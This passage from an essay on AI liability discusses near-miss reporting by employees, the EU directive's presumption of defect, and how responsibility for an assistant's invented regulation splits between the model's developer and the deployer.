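A version for AI could cover near misses and reports from individual employees. An engineer who notices the assistant inventing regulations, before any tenant has relied on one, could tell an independent body without fear of dismissal. That body could warn other deployers without naming the company. The logs would remain open to disclosure if someone later suffered a loss. Companies would still have a reason to avoid writing things down, but the EU's presumption of defect gives them a reason to keep records, since a company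 that can't produce relevant evidence risks losing the case.

### Are harm and control enough?

A more basic objection is that accountability doesn't need error types. On this view, it is enough to know that the tenant lost a month's higher rent and that the deployer controlled the product. Courts have held companies liable without finding out why a system made its error, and the new directive doesn't require proof of fault. Classifying the error as a slip or a gap may only delay the refund and give the companies more to argue about.

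This is largely right for the refund. A deployer that has confirmed that the number is wrong and the regulation doesn't exist can repay the tenant the same day. The tenant shouldn't have to wait for 30 paraphrases and a hearing on the developer's dissent.

But "control" is too vague when several companies are involved. The developer controlled how the model was trained, and the deployer controlled the handbook and the instruction to cite. Whose control mattered depends on which of these contributed to the error. The deployer needs to know this to decide whether to recover the money from the developer, and its engineers need to know it to choose a repair.

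Reviewers can leave out the knowledge test more easily than any other part of the record. It matters if the developer's defence is that the model could not have learned the answer, or if the deployer has to choose between adding documents and changing the model. In a small claim where nobody raises that defence, the reviewer can write "not tested" and go on to record who controlled what.
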